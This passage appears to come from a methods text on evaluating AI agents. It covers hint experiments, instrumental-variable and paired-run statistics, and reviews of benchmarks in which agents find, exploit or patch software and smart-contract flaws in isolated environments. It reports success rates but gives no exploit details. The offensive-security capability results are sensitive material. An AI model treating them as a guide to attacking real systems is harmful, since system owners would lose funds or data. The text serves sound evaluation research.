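An evaluator who has measured noticing directly might skip the formula and compare the success rate in runs where the agent noticed with the rate in runs where it didn't. Kraishan did this for all the injected tool faults together. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they treated the result as a problem and 55.7% of the runs where they didn't, so noticing appears to make no difference.

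The comparison is confounded, which means that something else affects both noticing and recovery. Agents noticed a missing tool 91% of the time but recovered from it only 40% of the time, because no retry could bring the tool back. They noticed wrong values much less often and recovered from them more often. The runs with noticing therefore contained more of the hard faults. Invented figures show how this can cancel out a real difference:

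| Fault | Recovered after noticing | Recovered without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 35 of 50 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Missing tool | 45 of 90 (50%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Both | 80 of 140 (57%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Recovery is 10 points more common after noticing for each fault, but the totals are equal.

Holding the type of fault fixed, Kraishan found that the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault. If a run had a 55.7% chance of recovery when the agent didn't notice, these odds would correspond to about 65% when it did. But some models may be better at both noticing and recovering. Holding the model fixed as well lowered the ratio to 1.29, or about 62% for the same run, and chance could explain a difference of that size (*p* = 0.098).

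Even that figure may not be the effect of noticing. Two runs with the same model and type of fault can still differ in how hard the task is or how much of it the agent had completed. Noticing can also result from a run going badly, since an agent may reread its inputs only after its order is rejected. That would make noticing look less helpful than it is. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) give the general rule for a variable that falls between a treatment and an outcome. Comparing cases by that variable's observed value has no valid causal interpretation unless the value is effectively random, given the treatment and the other recorded variables.

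### Using the hint as an instrument

Evaluators can randomly assign which agents get the hint, but not which ones notice. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they can encourage people to take a treatment but can't make them take it.

McDonald, Hiu and Tierney sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, reminding them to vaccinate their patients against flu. Among the 2,861 patients, 8.5% of both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated went to hospital with flu-related illness. As with noticing and recovery, the direct comparison shows no difference, and it may mislead for the same reason if doctors tended to vaccinate their frailer patients.

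The letters make it possible to estimate the vaccine's effect without comparing frail patients with healthy ones. They raised the vaccination rate from 19% to 31%, while hospital visits fell from 9.3% to 7.8%. If the letters affected health only through vaccination, the whole drop of 1.5 points came from the extra 12% of patients who got the vaccine. Dividing 1.5 points by 12% gives a reduction of about 12 percentage points for those patients. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 9 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the vaccine helped.

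Economists call the letter an *instrument*. A randomly assigned hint can play the same role, with noticing in place of vaccination. Suppose the hint raises the share of runs in which the agent notices from 30% to 90%, and the success rate from 20% to 65%. The effect of noticing is then:

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.30} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 0.75$$

For the runs that the hint changed, noticing raises the chance of success by 75 percentage points. This calculation requires a measure of noticing but, unlike the formula for *n*, doesn't require the hint to work every time.

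The result in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) applies to a group called *compliers*. Here these are the 60% of runs in which the agent notices with the hint but wouldn't without it. In another 30% it notices either way, and in 10% it doesn't notice even with the hint. Nobody can tell for certain which runs are compliers, because each run either has the hint or doesn't. The average effect of noticing among them can still be estimated, but only under four assumptions.

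First, the evaluator must assign the hint at random, or run every task both with and without it. Second, the hint must substantially change how often the agent notices, which the evaluator can check. The calculation divides by this change, so a small one magnifies any error.

The third assumption, the *exclusion restriction*, is that the hint affects success only by causing noticing, but leakage violates this. If 9 of the 45 extra successes per 100 runs came from leaked help to agents that would have noticed anyway, the true effect for the compliers would be 36/60, or 0.60. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that every change to a prompt combines the intended information with the text that carries it, so the assumption can never be taken for granted.

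An evaluator can partly check whether a hint raises success only by helping the agent notice the problem. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses the example of reminder letters that encourage households to install smart meters. If the letters affect households where nobody can install a meter, they must work through something other than installation. Similarly, an evaluator can take saved runs at the point where the agent has written that the stock figure is wrong, then continue some copies with the hint and some without it. If the hint still raises success, it must be helping in some other way, because the agent has already noticed the error.

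The last assumption is that the hint never prevents noticing. Runs in which the agent would notice only without the hint are called *defiers*. They might occur if a long hint about the calendar distracts the agent from the email. De Chaisemartin (2017) explains that with defiers, the calculation gives a weighted difference between the effects for compliers and defiers, which can be very misleading. Suppose 70% of runs are compliers with an effect of 0.5 and 10% are defiers with an effect of 1. The calculation gives (0.35 − 0.10)/0.60, or about 0.42, which is lower than either effect.

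### What the estimate applies to

Comparing the agents that noticed in hinted runs with those that noticed in unaided runs isn't fair, because the two groups contain different kinds of runs. In the example, the hinted group has 90 runs per 100 and the unaided group has 30, and the larger group includes all the compliers. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, point out that standard adjustments for events after the treatment don't estimate causal effects. They propose *principal stratification*, which groups cases by what would happen under both treatments. The hint can't move a run from one of these groups to another, so comparisons within a group are fair.

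The counts behind the example could look like this:

| Result per 100 runs | Unaided | With hint |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and succeeds | 18 | 65 |
| Notices and fails | 12 | 25 |
| Does not notice, succeeds | 2 | 0 |
| Does not notice, fails | 68 | 10 |

In the unaided runs, agents succeed 60% of the time after noticing and 3% of the time otherwise. This 57-point difference is smaller than the 75 points for the compliers because the agents that noticed unaided were in runs where success was harder. Of the 65 runs in which the agent noticed and succeeded with the hint, 18 would have had the same result without it. The other 47 came from the 60 compliers, a success rate of 78%.

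*A Binary IV Model for Persuasion* (Yu, 2024) goes further, using campaigns that encourage people to consume political information. If we also assume that the information never stops anyone from voting, the method divides compliers into those who would always vote, those who would never vote, and those who vote only if they get the information. For the agent, the equivalent assumption is that noticing never turns a success into a failure. The 60 complier runs then consist of 2 that succeed regardless, 45 that succeed only if the agent notices, and 13 that fail regardless. Without that assumption, 45 is the net gain, and noticing may have turned as many as 47 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures.

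*Principal Stratification* (Pearl, 2011) examines how useful such groups are for estimating the effects that people care about. This concern applies here because the hint determines which runs are compliers. A general reminder would change different runs from a plain statement of the fault, so the two hints could give different estimates even if both satisfied every assumption. The compliers' average is relevant to a developer planning an alarm that works much like the hint, because the compliers are roughly the runs that the alarm would change. The average is a weaker guide to what would happen if training taught the agent to notice faults by itself.

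Errors in measuring noticing also bias the estimate. Suppose a judge model detects noticing in 90% of the runs where it happens and wrongly reports it in 10% of the others. A real increase in noticing of 60 points then shows up as 48, and the estimated effect rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The estimate will be too low if agents mention the fault more often just because the hint mentioned it. The true effect on a success rate can't exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 suggests leakage, a faulty measure of noticing or chance.

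### Pairing runs by task

All of these calculations start from differences between success rates, which are uncertain when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 20 unaided runs and 16 of 20 informed runs of one task, *n* is again 0.25, but its 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.62. With 100 runs in each condition, the interval would still be 0.17 to 0.37.

Running the same tasks in both conditions gives a more precise estimate of the difference from the same number of runs. For example, an agent might attempt 50 tasks, once unaided and once informed, and complete 18 in both conditions, 12 only when informed, 2 only when unaided and 18 in neither. Its success rate would rise from 40% to 60%. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a 95% interval for the rise of about 1 to 39 points. Calculating the difference within each task narrows the interval to about 6 to 34 points,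 because it removes the variation due to some tasks being harder than others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same mathematics applies when comparing two conditions. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because scores on the same questions usually rise and fall together.

Comparing all the rungs of a hint ladder needs a slightly larger statistical model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analyses several language models at once, allows for differences between questions, and gives Miller's results when there are only two models. An evaluator could apply the same method to rungs instead of models. Mandujano Reyes also stresses correcting for the number of comparisons. Seven rungs make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about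 one pair would appear to differ even if the hints did nothing.

### Repeated runs are not new tasks

Running a task again reduces the noise from the agent's inconsistency, but not the noise from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. If this share is 50%, 50 runs made up of ten runs of each of five tasks give about as much information about the agent's average success rate as nine independent runs.

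Miller's sample-size formula shows how to trade one against the other. Let *m* be the number of tasks, *K* the number of runs per task in each condition, and *δ* the difference to detect. The formula simplifies to:

$$m \approx \frac{7.85 \times (\omega^2 + 2\sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *ω*² is how much the true difference varies between tasks, and *σ*² is the average variance between runs of the same task. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the values that Miller uses for illustration (*ω*² = 1/9 and *σ*² = 1/6), detecting a 20-point difference takes 88 tasks with one run per condition (176 runs in total), or 35 tasks with five (350 runs). Repeating runs makes sense when tasks take a lot of work to write and runs take little compute. It is also the only way to estimate *n* for an individual task.

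Some evaluators try to avoid repeat runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its output. Miller advises against this. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behavior and can make a task that the agent completes 60% of the time look like one it always completes.

The interval must also account for runs that are grouped, such as runs of the same task or of tasks from the same template. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large when it accounted for related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

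A simple remedy is to resample whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each task drawn, keep all its runs in every condition and with every wording of the hint.
3. Recalculate *n*, or the effect of noticing, from this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In Kraishan's study, agents noticed 58.8% of wrong values in 374 trials. Treating the trials as independent would give an interval of about 54% to 64%, but they came from only 24 tasks, and resampling by task gave a wider interval of 46% to 71%.

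### Ceilings and floors

If an agent already succeeds in 95% of unaided runs, a hint can't raise its score by more than 5 percentage points. This limit makes it hard to compare agents by their gains. Suppose a hint takes one agent from 20% to 80% and another from 85% to 97%. The first gains 60 points and the second 12, but the hint prevents 75% of the first agent's failures and 80% of the second's. Reporting both success rates, rather than only the gain, lets readers calculate these percentages.

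The outcome measure can also limit how much recovery a study can detect. In Kraishan's study, fault-free runs agreed with each other 63.3% of the time, which sets a rough limit on recovery. The limit varies by model, with agreement at 84.4% for the non-reasoning Claude model and 41.7% for three of the others. If a model's runs end in different states more than half the time even with working tools, any benefit from noticing a fault will be hard to detect.

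An evaluator can use control runs to check for this limit before attributing the remaining failures to execution. If the ordering agent fails in 20% of informed runs and 15% of control runs, most of the failures that remain after the hint are of a kind that also happens when the stock figure is right.

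## Finding a flaw and acting on it in security tests

Security benchmarks compare unaided and informed runs on software flaws. An agent has to find a flaw and then either *exploit* it, by using it to cause a specified kind of harm in an isolated copy of the system, or *patch* it, by correcting the code. The evaluator can tell the agent nothing about the flaw, name its type, give its location or describe it in full, and these options form a short hint ladder.

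Both ends of this scale correspond to real threats. A flaw that nobody has disclosed is a *zero-day*, and an attacker has to find it alone. Once someone publishes it, it becomes a *one-day*, and anyone can use the description to attack systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. An agent that needs the description is mainly a threat after publication. Defenders can't replace an audit with an agent that can only repair flaws it is told about.

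Security benchmarks vary widely in how much information they give the agent. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) compares seven other tests of how well agents repair flaws. One gives the agent no information, one varies the information over five levels, and the others provide anything from a specification of the software to the file and line of the flaw.

Tests that give an agent only one attempt per task may understate how much it helps to describe the flaw to the agent. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li et al., 2026) ran a simple agent with four different models on 40 tasks from CVE-Bench, with and without a description of the flaw. The description raised success on a single attempt by only 2 to 8 percentage points, for example from 18.3% to 26.1% for Kimi-K2.5. But over 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5 solved 37.5% of the tasks at least once with the description and 20.0% without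 it. Without the description, extra attempts added almost nothing, so the agent was mostly solving the same few tasks each time. The description gave it a chance at other tasks, which it completed only occasionally.

### BountyBench: four levels of information

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, set up 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws that had earned their finders a reward. The agents worked at four levels of information:

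1. Nothing about the flaw.
2. Its type, taken from a standard catalogue of weaknesses.
3. Its type and the title of the original report, which states in a few words what goes wrong.
4. The full report.

The table shows five of the eight agents' success at the two ends of the scale and at patching when told about the flaw. Each agent had up to three attempts. The models are now old, but later benchmarks use similar levels.

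| Agent | Exploit: nothing disclosed | Exploit: full report | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Telling the eight agents the type of flaw nearly doubled the combined value of the rewards for what they found, from $9,700 to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that the catalogue has fewer than 1,000 types. An agent could therefore give itself this hint by trying every type in turn, though each attempt could produce a false alarm.

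The gap between the first two columns reflects more than the difficulty of finding a flaw. At the highest level, the agent also received a program that checked for the required result, along with any data it needed, such as login details. This leakage raises the informed score. But an agent with no information could succeed by exploiting any of the system's known flaws, while an agent with the report had to exploit a particular one.

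In the benchmark's "Detect" task, nothing is disclosed to the agent, and it passes only if it submits a working exploit. An agent that recognised the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it would score zero. The 12.5% is therefore the success rate for both finding and exploiting a flaw without help.

Acting on a flaw also takes more than one skill. Codex with o3 patched 90% of the flaws it was told about but exploited only 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its tools, designed for editing code, help more with patching than with exploitation. Codex also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, and a refusal doesn't show whether the agent could have found or exploited the flaw.

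### AgentCyberRange: location first, then type

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of task and three levels of information for the agent. The web tasks contain 110 flaws in 15 real applications, which the agent can reach only through their web pages. At level 0 the agent gets the application's address, at level 1 the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and at level 2 the type of flaw on each page.

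The network tasks simulate eight company networks with 156 internal machines, and the agent has to take control of as many as it can. The agent gets an entry point at level 0, a map of the network at level 1, and specific flaws and other hints at level 2, such as where to find leaked login details.

The table gives average success over three attempts, in percent.

| Model | Web: level 0 | Web: level 1 | Web: level 2 | Network: level 0 | Network: level 1 | Network: level 2 |
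|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

On the web tasks, giving agents the flaw's location nearly doubled average success, from 10.4% to 19.3%, and adding its type raised success only to 20.4%. The type can still be a useful hint, since agents did much better when *BountyBench* disclosed it first. When each level of help includes all the earlier hints, the effect of a new hint depends on what the agent already knows.

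Much of the difficulty at level 0 is reaching the page where the flaw can be noticed. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those that were six away. A hint about a flaw's location can also help with execution, even if it doesn't include how to exploit the flaw. The agent has 150 steps per application to find and exploit an average of seven flaws, so fewer steps spent searching leave more for exploitation.

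GPT-5.5 still failed on two-thirds of the flaws when it had each flaw's page and type. Some of these must be failures of execution, but not necessarily all, because the agent still had to work out which input on the page was vulnerable.

The map made almost no difference to average success on the network tasks (14.8% without it and 13.9% with it), while the specific hints at level 2 raised success to 23.0%. Those hints both identify flaws and help with acting on them, so the rise cannot be attributed to either kind of help alone. Opus's network scores exclude 12 runs that ended in safety refusals.

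### EVMbench and the claim about discovery

The sharpest disagreement over finding and acting concerns *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money within seconds, usually for good. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released a benchmark of such flaws, most of them from public audit competitions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), it has three tasks:

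- **Detect:** the agent audits the code and writes a report, which earns credit for each known flaw it contains.
- **Patch:** the agent corrects the code without breaking its intended functions.
- **Exploit:** the agent takes funds from contracts on an isolated test blockchain, and a program checks the result.

On EVMBench, the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and scored 72.2% on exploitation. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) quotes the benchmark's conclusion that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". When agents fail, it is usually because they haven't found the flaw.

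The figures differ slightly between versions. OpenAI's announcement lists 117 flaws and a best exploitation score of 71.0%, while the version that Peng and colleagues used has 120 flaws and a best score of 72.2%. They also report two sets of figures for the effect of hints on exploitation, a rise from 65.2% to 95.7% and a rise from 62.5% to 95.8%. Including one more flaw in the second set would explain the difference, since 15 and 22 out of 23 give the first pair, and 15 and 23 out of 24 give the second.

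Comparing the detection score of 45.6% with the exploitation score of 72.2% doesn't support the conclusion, because the scores come from different sets of flaws. Detection covers all 120 flaws, while exploitation covers a selected 24, which may be easier to find. Hints were an addition to the exploitation task, so in the standard version the agent apparently has to find the flaw itself. It can't exploit a flaw it hasn't found, so if both tasks used the same flaws and were judged by the same standard, the exploitation score could not be higher than the detection score.

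The tasks also encourage different amounts of searching. OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stop auditing after finding one issue, but when asked to exploit a flaw, they have an explicit goal and keep trying until the funds are gone.

The hint experiments are better evidence because they use the same tasks with and without help. GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% on exploitation without hints, 76.4% when told which mechanism was broken, and 95.8% with additional "grading-level" hints. Naming the mechanism added 14 points, and the grading-level hints added another 19. If the grading-level hints describe the result that the grader looks for, as their name suggests, they may help the agent choose and check its response as well as find the flaw. More than half of the total rise is therefore not clearly due to finding the flaw.

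The evidence for patching is stronger. GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken, so it rarely had trouble with the repair itself.

### The re-evaluation

Peng and colleagues, of Zhejiang University and the blockchain security company BlockSec, first repeated the benchmark's detection and exploitation tasks with more combinations of model and harness. Their best detection score, 47.5%, was close to the original, but their exploitation scores were much lower. Without hints, GPT-5.2 reached at most 37.5%, compared with 62.5% in the hint experiments. This 25-point gap is larger than the 14 points gained by naming the mechanism. They ran most combinations only once, and GPT-5.2's score varied from 16.7% to 37.5% depending on the amount of reasoning.

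A newer test uses 22 real attacks, each involving one flaw, that took place after mid-February 2026. All the models had been released by then, so they could not have seen these flaws in training, whereas about 36 of the original benchmark's 40 code repositories dated from before August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on (65%), and the weakest agent detected 6 of 20.

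Five agents each attempted the exploitation task on all 22 incidents, with a limit of six hours per incident. None of the 110 attempts succeeded. Peng and colleagues conclude that this directly contradicts the claim that finding flaws is the main bottleneck.

### What the zero can show

The detection and exploitation tests used the same incidents but separate runs. In the exploitation run, an agent had no hints and no access to its earlier audit report, so it had to find the flaw again even if it had already named it in that report. The exploitation score of zero could therefore reflect a failure to find the flaws, a failure to exploit them, or both.

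Six of the 22 incidents involved clear errors within a single function, and all or nearly all agents detected them. The five agents made 30 attempts to exploit these six incidents, and every attempt failed. The agents are unlikely to have overlooked the flaw in most of those attempts, so these incidents are the best evidence in the study that agents had trouble exploiting flaws as well as finding them.

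Naming a flaw in a report is a low standard because the grader does not penalise false alarms. An agent can list 20 suspected flaws and get full credit for the one that is real. If it had to exploit a flaw, it would have to decide which of the 20 to pursue.

Judging by the logs, there were several causes. According to Peng and colleagues, agents spent most of their time reading code and examining the state of the blockchain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after repeated failed transactions, some didn't understand how the contract interacted with other contracts, and some couldn't put the necessary steps together. Not understanding these interactions could count as a failure of noticing or of execution, depending on how much an agent must understand before it has "found" the flaw.

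The two exploitation tests also required different amounts of work. *EVMbench* uses a clean test blockchain, sometimes with simplified stand-ins for other contracts, and gives partial credit for taking some of the funds. The new test uses a copy of the real blockchain from just before the attack. To score at all, the agent has to gather information from this copy, obtain the assets it needs and finish with a net profit. The harder preparation could reduce success to zero even if the agent exploits the flaw equally well in both tests. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their stricter setting explains part of the gap.

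When every agent scores zero, an evaluator should also rule out a fault in the test. The researchers selected only attacks that could be reproduced in an isolated environment, but a scripted solver would be a stronger check.

### Real incidents with the flaw disclosed

The missing comparison is to tell agents about the flaw in those 22 incidents and let them try again. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough substitute. It also uses real attacks, 541 in total, on copies of real blockchains. Its detection task withholds the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, while its exploitation task, which uses 200 of the cases, supplies both.

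With hints, Claude Opus 4.6 gained on average 37% of what the original attacker had made, after failing on all 22 incidents without hints in the same harness. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, reached 44%. These agents can therefore carry out some exploits on copies of real blockchains.

This doesn't prove that the disclosure caused the difference in scores. Huang and colleagues took their cases from a public collection of reproduced attacks going back to 2020, so the models may have seen solutions in training. The agents also had a tool that tested an attempt and calculated its profit, and partial profits counted. Any of these could have raised the score. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the zero to a general inability to exploit flaws in realistic conditions.

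### Where each test draws the line

The four tests of exploitation that also have a detection task use different definitions of finding:

| Test | What counts as finding | What the exploitation task discloses |
|---|---|---|
| *BountyBench* | A working exploit | The full report, a checking program and any data needed |
| *EVMbench* | A report that includes the flaw | Nothing by default; the mechanism and more in the hint experiments |
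| The 22 incidents | A report that includes the flaw | Nothing |
| *CyberChainBench* | The right function and type of flaw | The function and the type |

The definition of situational awareness can reverse the diagnosis of why an agent fails. Suppose that in 100 unaided runs, the agent identifies the flaw in 60, works out how it could cause a loss in 30, has a workable plan in 10 and succeeds in 8.

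| "Finding" means | Runs that find it | Success after finding |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the flaw | 60% | 13% |
| Knowing how it could cause a loss | 30% | 27% |
| Having a workable plan | 10% | 80% |

The three definitions give different results for the same runs. Under the first, the agent's main problem is acting on a flaw. Under the second, finding a flaw and acting on it are about equally hard, and under the third, the main problem is finding one.

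Detection in the 22 incidents is defined in something close to the first sense, so most of the understanding and planning counts as acting. The hints in *EVMbench* probably take the agent further, perhaps close to a plan once it has both kinds. They leave little to do, so discovery looks like the problem. Both results can be correct. The *EVMbench* conclusion is reasonable for patching but only partly supported for exploitation. The re-evaluation shows that a good detection score doesn't mean an agent can complete a real attack, but it doesn't establish whether finding or acting is the main obstacle.

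The response that a test requires also affects the diagnosis. In *BountyBench*, agents with commercial coding harnesses patched known flaws more often than they exploited them. In *CyberChainBench*, patching was harder, and the best score was below 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches also kept all the legitimate transactions working. If the score had counted only blocked attacks, Gemini would have seemed to act on flaws with almost no trouble.

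Newer agents can often find and repair flaws unaided. *CWE-bench* gives agents 250 tasks without telling them the type of flaw, where it is or how many places it occurs in. A patch passes only if it blocks the attacks and preserves the software's functions. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of its attempts. The agents never attempted the same tasks with the flaw disclosed, so the results don't show how many of the failures came from not finding it.

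Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by testing agents on each of the 22 incidents under three conditions: with the flaw withheld, identified, and fully explained. The tools and grader would stay the same. Evaluators could also have agents record the suspected flaw during the exploitation run, and grade that record separately. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of why agents fail at long security tasks, recommends tying checkpoints to evidence the agent can see and confirming that agents reach the point where the tested behavior begins. For the 110 failed attempts, that would mean counting how many agents had identified the right flaw before they tried to exploit anything.

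## Hints and longer reasoning in a test with flawed simulators

The 22 attacks on smart contracts left it unclear whether agents failed to find the flaws or failed to exploit them, partly because the researchers tested finding and exploiting in separate runs. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) recorded the diagnosis and the result in the same run, then tried to improve both by giving agents hints and having them reason longer. Their test, built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives the agent a routine laboratory job, which is to measure a material's thermal properties by heating a sample and fitting a simulator to its temperatures.

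### The task and its hidden flaws

The sample is a plate heated on its front face that loses heat to the air from its back face. The agent receives a simulator of heat flow through the plate and the readings from one experiment. It can run up to four more experiments, choosing the heater power, duration and thermometer positions. It then reports the plate's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it), its heat capacity (how much heat it stores) and how fast its back face loses heat. For each property, it gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

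The "real" sample is a more detailed simulation, so the evaluators know the true values exactly. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the sample has one of four physical features that the agent's simulator lacks, and no correct simulator is available:

- its conductivity changes with temperature;
- a glued joint inside the plate resists the flow of heat;
- the heated face radiates heat away;
- heat escapes through the sides.

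A simulator with missing physics can still appear to fit the data. In one practice task with a glued joint, the best fit looks nearly perfect on a graph, but the conductivity it gives is 12% too low. The small remaining errors reveal the problem because they form a pattern and reach about 25 times the thermometers' noise.

Other tasks have a simulator that calculates too coarsely, data that can't determine every property, or a menu of simulators to choose from. About 30% of the tasks are controls in which nothing is wrong. Nine models attempted every task three times.

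### Scoring a 95% range

The simplest measure is *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside the reported ranges. An honest agent should have a coverage of about 95%. But an agent could also get high coverage by reporting uselessly wide ranges, so Weston and colleagues rank the models by an *interval score*, where lower is better. For a range from *l* to *u* and a true value *y*:

$$\text{score} = \log_{10}\frac{u}{l} + 40 \times (\text{distance from } y \text{ to the range})$$

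The distance is also on the logarithmic scale, and it is zero if the range contains the true value. The score therefore penalizes a range much more for missing the true value than for being wide.

In a practice task where the true conductivity was 0.70, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a range from 0.80 to 1.75. On a log10 scale, this range is 0.34 wide and misses the true value by 0.058, so it scores 0.34 + 40 × 0.058, or 2.66 (lower is better). GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72, which scores 0.025. A wider range that included the true value, such as 0.35 to 1.40, would have scored 0.60, much better than Opus's answer.

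This sample's conductivity rose with temperature, and Opus had heated it strongly in every experiment. When Opus fitted two of the experiments, it got different conductivities. Extrapolating from these values to zero heating gives 0.71, so Opus had the data for a nearly correct answer but reported a compromise.

### Diagnosis and correction

The table shows how five models did at their default settings on the 38 tasks with missing physics. A weak experiment uses at most half the initial heater power.

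| Model | Named the missing physics | Coverage | Ran a weak experiment | Based its answer on one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89% | 99% | 50% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 94% | 70% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 62% | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25% | 56% | 42% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14% | 49% | 7% | 19% |

In the control runs, the three Claude 5.5 models had coverage of 99% to 100% with narrow ranges, which rules out a general inability to do the job. They also did well when a menu included the right simulator. On the three tasks where every simulator on the menu was wrong, their coverage fell to between 15% and 30%.

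A test of predictions alone would have missed the problem. The agents also had to predict the result of an experiment they weren't allowed to run. On the tasks with missing physics, Astra and the Claude 5.5 models gave correct ranges every time, presumably because the wrong properties made up for the missing physics well enough to predict temperatures.

To measure diagnosis, Weston and colleagues had two language models read each agent's conclusions without being told which model wrote them. A diagnosis counted only if both judges found that the agent had named the hidden effect as the cause of the misfit. The judges agreed on 98% of the conclusions, but nobody compared their labels with human ones. An earlier keyword search had found a diagnosis in 59% of Opus's runs and 58% of Astra's, which would have hidden the difference between the two models.

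Even when Opus named the physics, its ranges contained the true value in only 77% of cases, compared with 100% for Astra. When Astra did not name the cause, its ranges still contained the true value in 82% of cases.

These figures pool different flaws, which distorts them in the same way as Kraishan's comparison of runs with and without noticing. Opus never named side heat loss in 33 runs, and Astra named it once. Opus's coverage was also especially low on those tasks, at 35%. Calculated from the published figures, its coverage was about 54% across all the runs where it didn't name the cause, but about 69% excluding side heat loss. That exclusion reduces the apparent benefit of naming the cause from 23 points to about 8.

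The tasks with side heat loss also provide the best evidence that diagnosis and correction are separate. Neither model could name the flaw, but Astra's coverage on these tasks was 85%, 50 percentage points above Opus's. These tasks account for about 32 of the 39 runs behind Astra's 82%.

Naming the cause is a stricter standard than noticing a problem, because an agent may notice that the simulator doesn't describe the sample and work around this without knowing what is missing. Astra's experiments suggest that it often did so. It heated the plate gently so that properties that change with temperature stayed nearly constant, ended experiments before much heat could escape through the sides, and put thermometers inside the plate to measure on either side of a joint. Its final fits were typically off by 1.4 times the noise, compared with 21 times for Opus.

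Running a good experiment isn't enough. Sonnet ran a weak one in 48 runs, but in 37 of those it based its answer on data that the simulator could not fit. Coverage across the 48 runs was only 49%.

### Three hints

To find out whether the Claude 5.5 models could do better with advice, Weston and colleagues added one of three paragraphs to the instructions:

- **General practice:** check whether the data can determine each property, whether the remaining errors form a pattern and whether the calculation is fine enough.
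- **Wider ranges:** the ranges from the fitting tool assume that the simulator is right. If the evidence shows otherwise, estimate how wrong each property could be and widen its range.
- **Strategy:** if the evidence shows that the simulator is inadequate, find conditions in which it is still accurate, such as weaker heating, shorter times or different sensor positions. Confirm that it fits those data and base the answer on them.

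The table gives coverage on the tasks with missing physics, and the last column shows how much the strategy hint improved the interval score.

| Model | No hint | General practice | Wider ranges | Strategy | Score with strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 62% | 67% | 63% | 66% | 2.5 times better |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 55% | 56% | 57% | 1.6 times better |
| Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 52% | 50% | 56% | 1.8 times better |

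General practice helped only Opus, whose score improved by a factor of 1.4. The advice to widen ranges had no detectable effect on any model's coverage or score. Weston and colleagues conclude that reluctance to report wider ranges was not the models' problem. But the advice applies only if the agent has concluded that the simulator is inadequate, so the result doesn't show what these models would do if told that the simulator was wrong.

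None of the three hints tells the agent what the simulator leaves out. The general practice hint is close to rung 1 of the hint ladder. The other two describe a response, so they are conditional versions of rung 5. The experiment has no informed run, such as one that adds, "The sample loses heat through its sides, and the simulator leaves this out." Without one, we can't calculate what share of the failures came from not noticing the flaw. The unaided runs also contained hints, since many of the task descriptions asked for ranges that allowed for "any inadequacy of the supplied model".

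### Why the strategy improved scores but not coverage

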